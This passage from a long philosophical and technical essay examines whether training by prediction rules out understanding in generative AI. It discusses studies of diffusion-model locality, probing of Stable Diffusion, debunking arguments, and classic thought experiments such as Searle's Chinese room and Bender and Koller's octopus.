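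The theory matched UNets somewhat less closely. These are convolutional networks that also process shrunken copies of the image and can therefore draw on all of it. On faces, the version of the theory in which patches stay in their original positions matched the UNet best. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, and the UNet had apparently learned to use position. The edges of the picture also indicate position. When the researchers removed the edges by treating the left side as continuous with the right, a network trained on digits produced something more like texture, as the theory predicted.

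All of these networks were small, and their images were no more than 32 pixels across. Most current image generators also use attention, which lets any part of the picture affect any other part at once and so violates the theory's main assumption. Kamb and Ganguli tested one such network, and agreement fell to 0.77. In the largest group of its outputs, the network seemed to form a recognisable object from the mosaic that the theory predicted, often separating it from a smoother background. Other outputs were recognisable pictures that looked little like the prediction. The theory doesn't explain what attention contributes in either case.

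### Where locality comes from

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes mainly from the training images. If it came only from the design of convolutional networks, the patch theory would apply to a narrow and ageing class of models. They measured how much each output pixel changes when an input pixel changes, in a UNet and in a transformer trained on the same photographs. The transformer's attention can reach the whole picture, yet both networks relied on similar neighbourhoods of pixels, which shrank as the noise decreased. These neighbourhoods also resembled those of the Wiener filter, the best noise-removing formula that uses only weighted sums of pixels. This filter has no network design, and its weights follow from how pixel values vary together across the training set.

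In ordinary photographs, nearby pixels are the most strongly correlated, so a model that follows the correlations appears to rely on a pixel's neighbours. But a network trained on centred faces used more distant pixels that were correlated with the one it was correcting, such as pixels in one eye when correcting the other.

Lukoianov and colleagues then changed the correlations deliberately by adding a faint letter W in a random colour to every image in CIFAR10, so that all the pixels along the W varied together. They trained a UNet from scratch on the altered images. At low noise levels, the pixels that affected its predictions formed a W instead of the usual compact neighbourhood. The experiment shows that correlations in the data can override a convolutional network's usual bias towards nearby pixels. The design still matters where it sets a hard limit, as in Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet,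 which can't use anything outside a square of 17 by 17 pixels at any one step. In the revised abstract of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues describe the main role of a network's design as capturing locality patterns that are already in the data. An image model, like a language model, learns from its training data which elements are useful for predicting which others.

Lukoianov and colleagues also tested how well several theories predict the images a trained UNet produces. Kamb and Ganguli's formulas did much worse here, with a mean r² of 0.30 on CIFAR10, 0.28 on MNIST and 0.80 on faces. The networks, image sizes and ways of averaging differed, so these figures do not contradict the earlier ones, but they suggest that the close fit depends on the set-up. When Lukoianov and colleagues replaced the square neighbourhoods with ones calculated from pixel correlations, the figures rose to 0.59,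 0.49 and 0.90. A second UNet of the same design, trained from a different random start, matched the first better than any formula did, at 0.85, 0.97 and 0.98. Trained networks therefore share a good deal that neither theory accounts for. These results alone do not show whether the remainder is more pixel statistics or something closer to a representation of objects.

### Scene layout in a larger model

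Earlier research had found signs of such representations in a larger system. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) examined an early version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that generates pictures from written descriptions. It was trained without explicit information about depth. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and kept 617 after discarding those that were distorted, unsuitable or lacking in depth. Other programs then estimated which part of each picture was the foreground object and how far away each region appeared to be.

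The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, to recover this information. In the final step of generation, the overlap between the foreground that the probes identified and the estimated one was 0.85, where 1 is complete overlap. Probes trained on a randomised copy of the network reached 0.30. The typical error for depth was 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the randomised copy. Most of this information appeared within the first five of 15 steps, while the picture still looked like noise. In one example, the probes recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5, but the program that estimates depth from pictures failed on the same image until step 11.

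A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Chen and colleagues also altered the activations during the first few steps until the probe placed the foreground object somewhere else. They kept the written description and starting noise the same. The object in the finished picture tended to move toward the new position. Its median overlap with that position was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. In one series of pictures, a motorbike shifted across the scene. Changing the depth information likewise changed the depth of the finished scene.

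These results are hard to explain if the model only matches small patches, because the activations specified where an object would be before it was visible, and the model used them to put it there. Chen and colleagues also found this information more clearly in attention layers than in convolutional ones. It became clearer in the convolutional layers only where the network had shrunk the image so far that a small filter covered much of it. This fits Kamb and Ganguli's results, since a purely local model lacks information about overall layout. The evidence is limited, though, because the depth figures were another program's estimates and Stable Diffusion also learned from captions. Representing what is near and far also falls well short of understanding what a motorbike is.

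The small convolutional networks are the most favourable case for the prediction argument. The formulas that predict their pictures contain training patches and measures of similarity but nothing that stands for a shoe or a leg, yet the networks still generate new pictures of shoes. Such systems can produce originality and apparent structure without any grasp of the object depicted, so neither is evidence of understanding by itself. To extend this explanation to Stable Diffusion, a sceptic would have to show that patches and similarity also account for its pictures, including the way a foreground object moves when researchers alter the activations in a few layers.

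## Training task and learned mechanism

Developers trained Stable Diffusion to remove noise, and it came to hold information about which parts of a scene are near and which are far. The training task alone gave no reason to expect this. Many sceptics nevertheless start from premise P1, that developers train generative models only to predict, and conclude that the finished models only predict. This conclusion needs a further argument, because P1 is about how developers train a model, not what the model does afterwards.

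### The debunking argument

People ordinarily treat solving a puzzle or giving sensible advice as evidence of thought, and chatbots can do both. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call those who accept at least some ascriptions of mental states to language models inflationists, and those who reject them all deflationists. One deflationist strategy is to grant the behaviour but argue that its causal history stops it from counting as evidence of a mind. Similarly, a teacher who learns that a pupil had the answer sheet stops counting full marks as evidence that the pupil knows algebra, although the pupil may still know it.

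The argument comes in four forms. It can appeal to a model's training or to its mechanism, and it can conclude that mental states are unnecessary to explain the behaviour or that they are impossible. Two of the examples that Grzankowski and colleagues give concern conscious experience, which is a separate question, but they show the pattern:

| Conclusion | Argument from training | Argument from mechanism |
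|---|---|---|
| Mental states are unnecessary | Models learn from text full of people's reports of their experiences, which explains why they produce such reports | A model's apparent assertions are successful token predictions, so nobody needs to suppose that it has beliefs |
| Mental states are impossible | Understanding requires a history of working out what speakers intend, which models lack | Models multiply matrices and have no body, and pain requires a body |

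To show that mental states are unnecessary, a deflationist has to establish that the explanation from training competes with the mental one and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the two usually compete. A neuroscientist can trace the nerve signals that made someone reach for a glass of water, but few people would infer that she was not thirsty. "Trained to predict the next token" also covers many tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting the end of a syllogism about Socrates is a logical one. The training objective is the same whether a model could do well on such items by recalling familiar strings or by learning to add and infer.

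Deflationists usually claim that their explanation is better because it is simpler. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good, and that the explanation from training is uninformative. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts an object away, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model passes because it can keep track of what others believe, it should also pass quite different tests of the same ability. If it passes by matching the wording to familiar examples, small changes should make it fail. These hypotheses lead to different predictions, but the fact that developers trained the model to predict tokens is compatible with both, so it cannot count in favour of shallow matching.

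This reply defeats the debunking argument as a proof, but a weaker version survives. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first:

new odds of capacity = old odds × P(behaviour | capacity) / P(behaviour | shallow matching)

Suppose that a model able to track beliefs would pass the standard Sally-Anne test 95 per cent of the time, and that a model matching familiar wording would pass it 90 per cent of the time because the web contains many descriptions of the test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is tracking beliefs rather than matching wording by only 1.06. On a new kind of test, where the figures might be 80 and 10 per cent, a pass multiplies them by 8. Facts about training therefore affect how strongly a particular success supports the claim that a model has a capacity, although they cannot show that the capacity is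 absent.

The claim that models cannot have mental states needs stronger premises. Bender and colleagues, for example, argue that a model trained without a listener can have no picture of its reader. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that representing people's intentions might help a model predict what they write, and that a model might learn to do so without ever having had a listener. They add that cognitive science is too young for anyone to say with confidence what kind of history understanding requires. The first reply is a conjecture about what models learn, and experiments on trained models have to test it. The deflationist's claim that models have not learned to represent intentions needs evidence just as much.

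### Describing a system in simpler terms

Arguments from mechanism often rest on the redescription fallacy, which here means inferring that a system lacks some cognitive capacity because its operations amount to linear algebra or next-token prediction. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this inference to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

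The inference becomes valid if the critic adds evidence that nothing fitting the simpler description could have the capacity. Such evidence exists for a word-pair model, which uses only the last word and so cannot make a verb agree with a subject four words back. The description "predicts the next token" sets no comparable limit, because it specifies the model's output but not how the model uses its context to produce it.

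Anyone who says that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor has to explain why the description should stop there. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) points out that a stricter reductionist could call the model a number cruncher and deny that it does anything with tokens at all. People reject that description because developers adjusted the numbers to improve the predictions. By the same reasoning, further training can give a model a further function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started adding colours and moulds for children. WD-40, by contrast, is still a product for displacing water, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers have not reformulated it for that purpose. The paper treats language models as similar to Play-Doh because developers go on to train them to answer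 questions and give advice.

They also argue that the reductive description leaves things unexplained, such as why one model answers questions about baseball well and another gives good baking advice. Both models predict the next token, so next-token prediction does not explain the difference. They compare the reductive view with the "gene's eye view" in biology, on which natural selection acts only on genes. Biologists found that they also had to describe how genes work together in whole genomes and organisms. Similarly, a model builds sentences token by token, but explaining why the sentences make sense requires describing the relations it has learned among tokens.

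This argument shows only that "next-token predictor" is an incomplete description. A pocket calculator's function is to give correct sums, but we don't conclude from this that it understands arithmetic. The three philosophers deliberately leave open whether language models are sensitive to meaning.

### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection is the best-known example of a simple criterion that produced complicated mechanisms. Keller and Eisenmann note that selection for survival and reproduction led animals to defend territory and form social bonds, and they argue that sceptics wrongly infer simple processing from a simple training objective. Scott Alexander develops the comparison in his Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners reproduce, but someone working through a sum is thinking about steps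 such as carrying the one, not about reproduction, even indirectly.

Alexander distinguishes several levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped the human genome, and the genome builds a brain that learns, on one influential theory, by predicting its sensory input. In his analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to the brain's learning process. In both brains and models, learning produces a further level, consisting of procedures that need not resemble the criterion that produced them. His example is Anthropic's research on how its Claude models predict where a line of text will break, which is next-token prediction because a line break is a token. The researchers found that the model tracks its position in the line along a curve that winds like a helix through a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating such curves, although the training objective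 doesn't specify a helix.

The comparison with evolution refutes the principle that a system can do only what its training criterion specifies. It does not show that any given model has learned to reason, since evolution also produced sponges, which do not reason. Finding out which mechanisms a model has learned, including whether it plans ahead, requires experiments on that model.

### What post-training changes

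Developers of today's chatbots train their models further after teaching them to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Millière and Buckner describe it, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answer that people preferred. Finally, they adjust the language model's weights so that its answers earn higher scores. For mathematics and programming, they can instead reward answers that pass an automatic check.

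Training with rewards differs most clearly from pre-training when most people are wrong. Suppose nine out of ten web pages give the same wrong answer to a riddle and the tenth gives the right one. A model that minimises its loss on those pages gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, because that is its frequency in the text. Suppose developers then give a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. The average reward equals the probability of the right answer, so training pushes that probability from 0.1 towards 1. The model still assigns a probability to every token, but these probabilities no longer estimate what a person would have written next.

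As stated, P1 is therefore false of deployed chatbots. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. He therefore rejects the reply a deflationist might make, that post-training only adds a superficial style to an otherwise unchanged predictor. One of his examples is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights are public. Some of its political censorship comes from filters around the official app, but some is in the weights. Outside groups reduced the censorship in the weights through further training, and the resulting models kept their ability to reason.

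Lin also separates the model from the system around it. GeneGPT, a program that lets a language model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The improvement shows that nobody can infer from a pre-training objective what a deployed system will do. It is weaker evidence about cognition, because the databases supplied much of what the model lacked.

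A deflationist can answer the inflationist by repairing P1 to say that developers train models only to predict tokens and to produce output that scores well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold a version of this view. A reward, like a loss, depends on the output and not on how the model arrived at it. If raters prefer confident answers, a model can earn reward by sounding confident.

However, this repair removes much of the reason for believing P2. Whether a program runs or an equation holds does not depend on which words people tend to put together, so a model that learns from such checks receives information that word co-occurrence did not supply. Inflationists still cannot rest their whole case on post-training, because a deflationist may restrict the conclusion to base models. The grammar experiments are more useful against that narrower conclusion, since prediction alone produced those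 results.

### The marks that prediction leaves

The comparison with evolution can also support the sceptic's case. People get backache partly because human spines evolved from those of four-legged animals, and a taste for fat that helped when food was scarce does harm when food is plentiful. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for similar mismatches in language models in *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression is another name for next-token prediction). They expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and better when the correct answer is likely text, even where likelihood has nothing to do with correctness.

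Their reasoning about likely answers uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. When only one output is correct, the first factor should determine the answer, but a model's estimate of it is imperfect, so near misses keep some probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a fit of 0.9 and a near miss a fit of 0.1. If both are equally common in ordinary text, the correct answer has a probability of 0.9. If the near miss is 20 times as common, the products are 0.9 and 2, and the near miss has a probability of 0.69. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

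One of their tests used rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The same simple rule decodes any text. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped in unexpected words of the same length to make less likely versions, then shuffled the words of those versions to make very unlikely ones. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences correctly but only 13 per cent of the very unlikely ones. Its mistakes often used more familiar wording, such as "Annabeth" for "Annathon" and "Prophetic" for "Copyright".

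The effect also appeared outside ciphers. GPT-4 reversed lists of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53 per cent of the time when it was not. It also did better on more common tasks. It was better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It was much better at decoding rot-13 than a shift of two letters, which is no more complicated but about 60 times rarer on the internet. GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test words correctly, so a lack of spelling knowledge does not explain its trouble with ciphers.

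This is the deflationist's best evidence that the training task still shapes the finished system. It also counts against the charge that explanations from training yield no predictions, because McCoy and colleagues derived their hypotheses from the training task and then confirmed them. But they predicted only that some tasks would be harder for language models than others, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming the models cannot do the harder ones. GPT-4 must have been using the cipher to some extent to reach 13 per cent, because a system that only favoured likely English would almost never produce the exact words of a shuffled sentence such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". The results fit a mixture of decoding and guessing, with more guessing when the decoding is uncertain.

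If the effects come from prediction, training for something else should weaken them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks. For instance, it scored 99.9 per cent when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, against 100 per cent for the usual first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely.

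A remaining difference can be hard to see when scores are high, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much better than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used more tokens in its hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely, and far more to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although it got nearly all of both right. They conclude that training for reasoning reduces the signs of prediction but may not remove them. This would be expected if o1 was trained for both prediction and reasoning, though OpenAI has not published the details of its training.

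The later paper *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the cipher result as a success for computational-level analysis, which derives a system's likely behaviour from the problem it has to solve. It repeats the GPT-4 figures without updating them. All these numbers describe models from 2023 and 2024, so they are evidence about how training shapes a system and should not be read as current models' error rates.

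### Block's lookup table

Some sceptics argue that a language model works merely by retrieving what it has stored. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case in which a large team spends a very long time writing down a sensible reply to anything a questioner might say. A machine, now often called "Blockhead", looks up these replies and converses as well as any adult. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

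Millière and Buckner take seriously the hypothesis that language models are Blockheads, and they think refuting it requires evidence. Neural networks can memorise random labels for millions of examples, where there is no pattern to learn, and language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text word for word.

A lookup table cannot fully explain a language model, though. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, while the models that Millière and Buckner discuss have between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² weights. Even the tiny fraction of sequences that make sense would not fit in a table of that size. A model also gives sensible continuations to text that nobody has written before, such as the shuffled sentences in McCoy and colleagues' tests, for which it had no stored answer. Lin describes the weights as a lossy compression of the training data and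 most output as a recombination of patterns from many sources. Researchers can check whether a particular passage is a copy.

None of this makes a language model intelligent. A system that isn't a lookup table can still rely on shallow patterns, as the small image generators do when they combine patches. Block's example supports a claim both sides need, that conversation alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent. Deflationists who use the example to discredit a model's good answers must therefore accept evidence about its internal workings, even when that evidence goes against them.

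### LeCun's compounding errors

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that generating text one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that the answer can never get back. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent and 500 tokens, this gives 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the error rate:

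| Errors per token | Chance that 500 tokens contain no error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. At an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a 500-token answer contains five errors on average. If the errors are independent, almost every answer contains at least one. If they cluster, so that one answer in ten contains 50 and the others none, 90 per cent of answers are free of errors. Clustering is plausible where a model handles some topics well and others badly.

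Dependence between errors can also make long answers less reliable. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models on replacing each letter in a string with the next one in a short alphabet, a task in which every position is independent of the others. One of the curves it compares with the results shows accuracy for a string of N letters falling as e^(−aN − bN²), where e is the base of natural logarithms. LeCun's formula is the case where b = 0. If b were positive, the error rate would rise as the string got longer, and long answers would fail even more often than that formula implies.

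His assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest. Many different token sequences can express a correct answer, so an odd word choice need not be an error. A model cannot erase a token it has produced, but it can write that an earlier step was wrong and redo it, and a reasoning model can do this before it begins its final answer. Suppose a model makes errors in 1 per cent of tokens but catches and repairs 95 per cent of those errors. The rate of lasting errors is then 0.05 per cent, and the chance of a correct 500-token answer rises from 0.7 to 78 per cent.

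Measurements of long tasks show how far practice has moved from the 1 per cent example. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 it reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

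If a task of this kind took 100,000 tokens, a number chosen only for illustration, a success rate of one half would require about seven lasting errors per million tokens on LeCun's formula. So either errors have become very rare or the systems repair most of them. METR's figures show that models have completed tasks far longer than a 500-token answer while producing one token at a time. The figures do not show that accuracy stops falling with length, since by definition the models fail half the time at these lengths.

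### Prediction in brains

Some neuroscientists think the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. If this theory, called predictive coding, is right, then prediction is compatible with thought. The philosopher Andy Clark argued for this view of the brain in *Whatever Next?* (2013), and Astral Codex Ten applies it to language models. A child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", so learning by prediction can produce the ability to do arithmetic as well as a record of what teachers say.

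The parallel is only as strong as predictive coding, which remains disputed as a general account of the brain, and even according to the post, the two kinds of prediction are not exactly alike. The parallel still challenges P2, because anyone who defends that premise and accepts predictive coding has to name something other than prediction that brains have and language models lack.

In *Generating Meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo, Karl Friston, Clark and colleagues argue that living things predict in order to act. An animal must anticipate what it will sense if it moves, and move in ways that keep it alive. Acting also tests its predictions. A child who wonders whether a cup will tip over can push it, but a model in pre-training receives whatever text comes next and cannot intervene to find out what would have happened otherwise. They consider this contact with the world through action essential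 to genuine understanding.

Their objection is more specific than the prediction argument. It is to passive learning rather than to prediction itself, so it would apply equally to a system that learned passively by some other method. It applies less clearly after post-training, in which developers can let a model run a program and adjust its weights according to the result. Such a model learns from the consequences of its own output, although nothing it needs to survive depends on them.

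## Linguistic form and meaning

A text can have a meaning that the system that produced it doesn't understand, as when a photocopier copies a recipe. Applied to language, premise P3 says that a system that has learned only how words go together does not understand them. The best-known arguments for this premise are thought experiments about a locked room, a dictionary and an octopus. Replies to them depend on what gives words their meaning, and several would show only that a model's sentences mean something, not that the model understands them.

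### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who found his hamburger burnt and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story did not include this detail. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story. Searle (1980) argued against this claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

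The philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify each symbol only by its shape, and tell him which symbols to hand out when certain others come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. His answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The argument runs:

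(1) A computer program operates on symbols only by their shape.

(2) A person could carry out any such program for Chinese and still not understand Chinese.

(3) So carrying out a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

The argument covers language models, since a person with enough time could do a transformer's multiplications by hand.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rules, scratch paper and stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. In the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the story makes us "focus on the wrong agent". Searle responds by letting the man memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and even work outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

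This response assumes that if some part of a person understood Chinese, the person would too, which is open to doubt. Part of the brain judges distance by comparing the images from the two eyes, yet most people could not explain the calculation. A defender of the systems reply can likewise say that the man contains a Chinese-speaking system whose workings he cannot access. Searle answers that the man's English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. But whether the Chinese part knows only that is the point in dispute, and the man's own report cannot settle it. Searle similarly complains that his opponents credit the system with understanding only because it gives good answers. Block's lookup table supports that complaint, but Searle's story does not prove that the whole system lacks understanding.

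Searle's conclusion that running a program is not enough for understanding has little to do with prediction. He applies it even to a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, which he pictures as a man turning valves in a huge set of water pipes. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines that do. In his view, thinking depends on the brain's causal powers, which a program does not have just by being a program. A sceptic who relies on Searle would therefore have to draw the same conclusion about a program that learned language exactly as children do.

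Other critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replies that the man in the room might then receive some symbols from the camera and hand out others that move the robot's legs, but he would not know it. Searle adds that anyone who proposes the robot has already conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols.

### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

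The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agreed with Searle about pure symbol manipulation, but thought that a connection to the world could supply what was missing. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it is about. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up one unknown word leads only to others. Codebreakers sometimes manage something similar with ancient scripts, but they already speak a language and know about the world. For someone learning a first language this way, Harnad thinks the task is impossible:

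(1) A purely symbolic system connects each symbol only to other symbols.

(2) Connections to symbols that mean nothing to the system cannot give a symbol a meaning for the system.

(3) So the symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

Harnad calls such meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads. In a note, he adds that access to all of Chinese literature would not help the learner.

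But not every word needs its own connection to the world. Someone who has learned from experience to pick out horses and stripes can recognise a zebra on first sight if told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and Harnad thinks the rest of a language can grow from a basic set of grounded words in the same way. He also proposes testing whether a system can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. The symbols of a machine that passed would have meanings of their own, though he allows that the machine might still lack "subjective meaning". Harnad gives engineers a requirement they could meet, while on Searle's view connecting a program to a camera would not make it understand.

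Language models do not fit neatly into the argument. Harnad defined a symbol system as one that follows explicit rules, which he thought excluded neural networks. He proposed using a network to link words to objects by learning to sort sensory images into categories. A text-only language model is a network of the general kind he recommended, but without the sensory images. Premise 1 is not strictly true of it, because its activations are not symbols defined in terms of one another. Still, it has only received words about horses, so the problem of how its word "horse" connects to horses remains.

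### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), apply the problem to learning from text. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. They define understanding as recovering i from e. They distinguish communicative intent from an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses. "It's cold in here" always describes the temperature, but a speaker may say it to get someone to shut the window.

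In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, since a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus replies with praise that B used to give in similar exchanges. A finds the reply meaningful because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it has nothing useful to send.

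(1) Meaning links forms to something outside language.

(2) Training on form alone supplies only the forms.

(3) Nobody can learn a link between two things from only one of them.

(4) So a model trained on form alone cannot learn meaning.

Searle assumes that his room gives perfect answers and asks whether it understands. Bender and Koller consider how a system learns, and predict that one trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave GPT-2 the bear emergency from their octopus thought experiment, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A sensible answer from a later model would not settle whether their prediction is right, because the web contains plenty of advice about bears, while the octopus had heard mostly chat.

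Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text makes no difference in principle, because people always have new things to say and a learner without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But they overlook that a learner could pick up general patterns, as the small transformers in the grammar experiments did when they made verbs agree in phrases they had never seen. Whether such patterns can include anything about meaning depends on premise 3.

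Computer code is a useful test of that premise. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no examples of what the programs do when they run. They argue that it could not learn to execute a program. Colleagues pointed out that public code contains unit tests, which state what a function should return, for example that add(2, 3) should give 5. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Yet a unit test is also text, and learning what the function does would help a model predict the "5". The forms in a training set can therefore carry information about things other than form, though experiments are needed to determine how much of it a model extracts.

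They also appeal to research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a speaker played with them but not when they heard recordings. Toddlers learn words best when they and an adult are attending to the same thing. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it does not rule out other ways of learning. It is also mainly evidence about interaction rather than contact with objects, because the television programmes had pictures but gave the children no one to interact with.

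Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only to predict strings. They exempt models trained on text paired with photographs, and even models trained on text that people have labeled to show that one sentence logically follows from another. Their argument therefore does not cover many current chatbots, though it may cover the chatbots' base models.

### Meaning as relations among concepts

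The octopus argument assumes that meaning involves something outside language. According to inferential-role (or conceptual-role) theories, a word's meaning lies in its connections to other concepts and the inferences it supports. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that text reveals many of these connections and that language models have learned some of them.

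"Prediction from Surrounding Elements and the Case Against Cognition in Generative AI" begins its discussion of meaning with words that mean something but refer to nothing. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although none can exist, and can reason about the King of San Francisco, who does not exist. Even ordinary objects raise difficulties, since a postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. People can apply the word to these cases without having considered them all when they learned it, because they know that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Similarly, students can think usefully with the equation force = mass × acceleration without being able to say what mass ultimately is.

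These examples count against equating meaning with reference, which Bender and Koller do not quite do. Their relation M links expressions to communicative intents, which can concern a bank account or a purely imaginary world. A sentence about the King of San Francisco can express an intent even if there is no such king. Piantadosi and Hill's case is stronger on learning. They argue that because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, a learner can work backwards from the writing to the relations among the concepts, much as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements. Mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one of them over time.

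They cite experiments in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the arrangement of colours by similarity, and other models, given a few examples matching words to actual colours, could match the rest of their colour words. Researchers have also matched words across two languages without a dictionary, using only the patterns within each language. Bender and Koller discuss related work on translation and draw the opposite conclusion, that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would show that translation does not require understanding. Each side interprets the finding using its own definition of meaning, so the finding cannot settle the disagreement.

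If meaning is conceptual role, researchers cannot determine what a model means from its design, training data or training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. This conflicts with premise P2, which infers what a model has learned from its training task. Because these relations are between states inside the system, the theory applies to understanding as well as to the meaning of sentences. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models have part of what people have. The octopus, for example, knows some things about coconuts but not what they look like.

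The main difficulties are holism and truth conditions. Holism is the view that a word's meaning depends on its connections to every other concept. If so, two people who disagree about anything connected with coconuts mean slightly different things by "coconut", and it becomes hard to say how they can disagree about coconuts. Further training that altered one belief-like connection in a model would also change the meaning of its whole vocabulary. Piantadosi and Hill accept some of this, saying that when credit cards changed what counts as payment, the meaning of "postage stamp" shifted too. A defender can say that communication needs only similar meanings, but then has to explain which similarities matter and how much. Counting only some connections as part of a word's meaning would avoid the problem, but the defender would have to specify which ones.

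A sentence's truth conditions are what the world would have to be like for it to be true. Relations among symbols can leave them open, as a small example from logic shows. Suppose a system has two symbols, P and Q, and an operation ∘ that combines them:

P ∘ P = P

P ∘ Q = Q

Q ∘ P = Q

Q ∘ Q = Q

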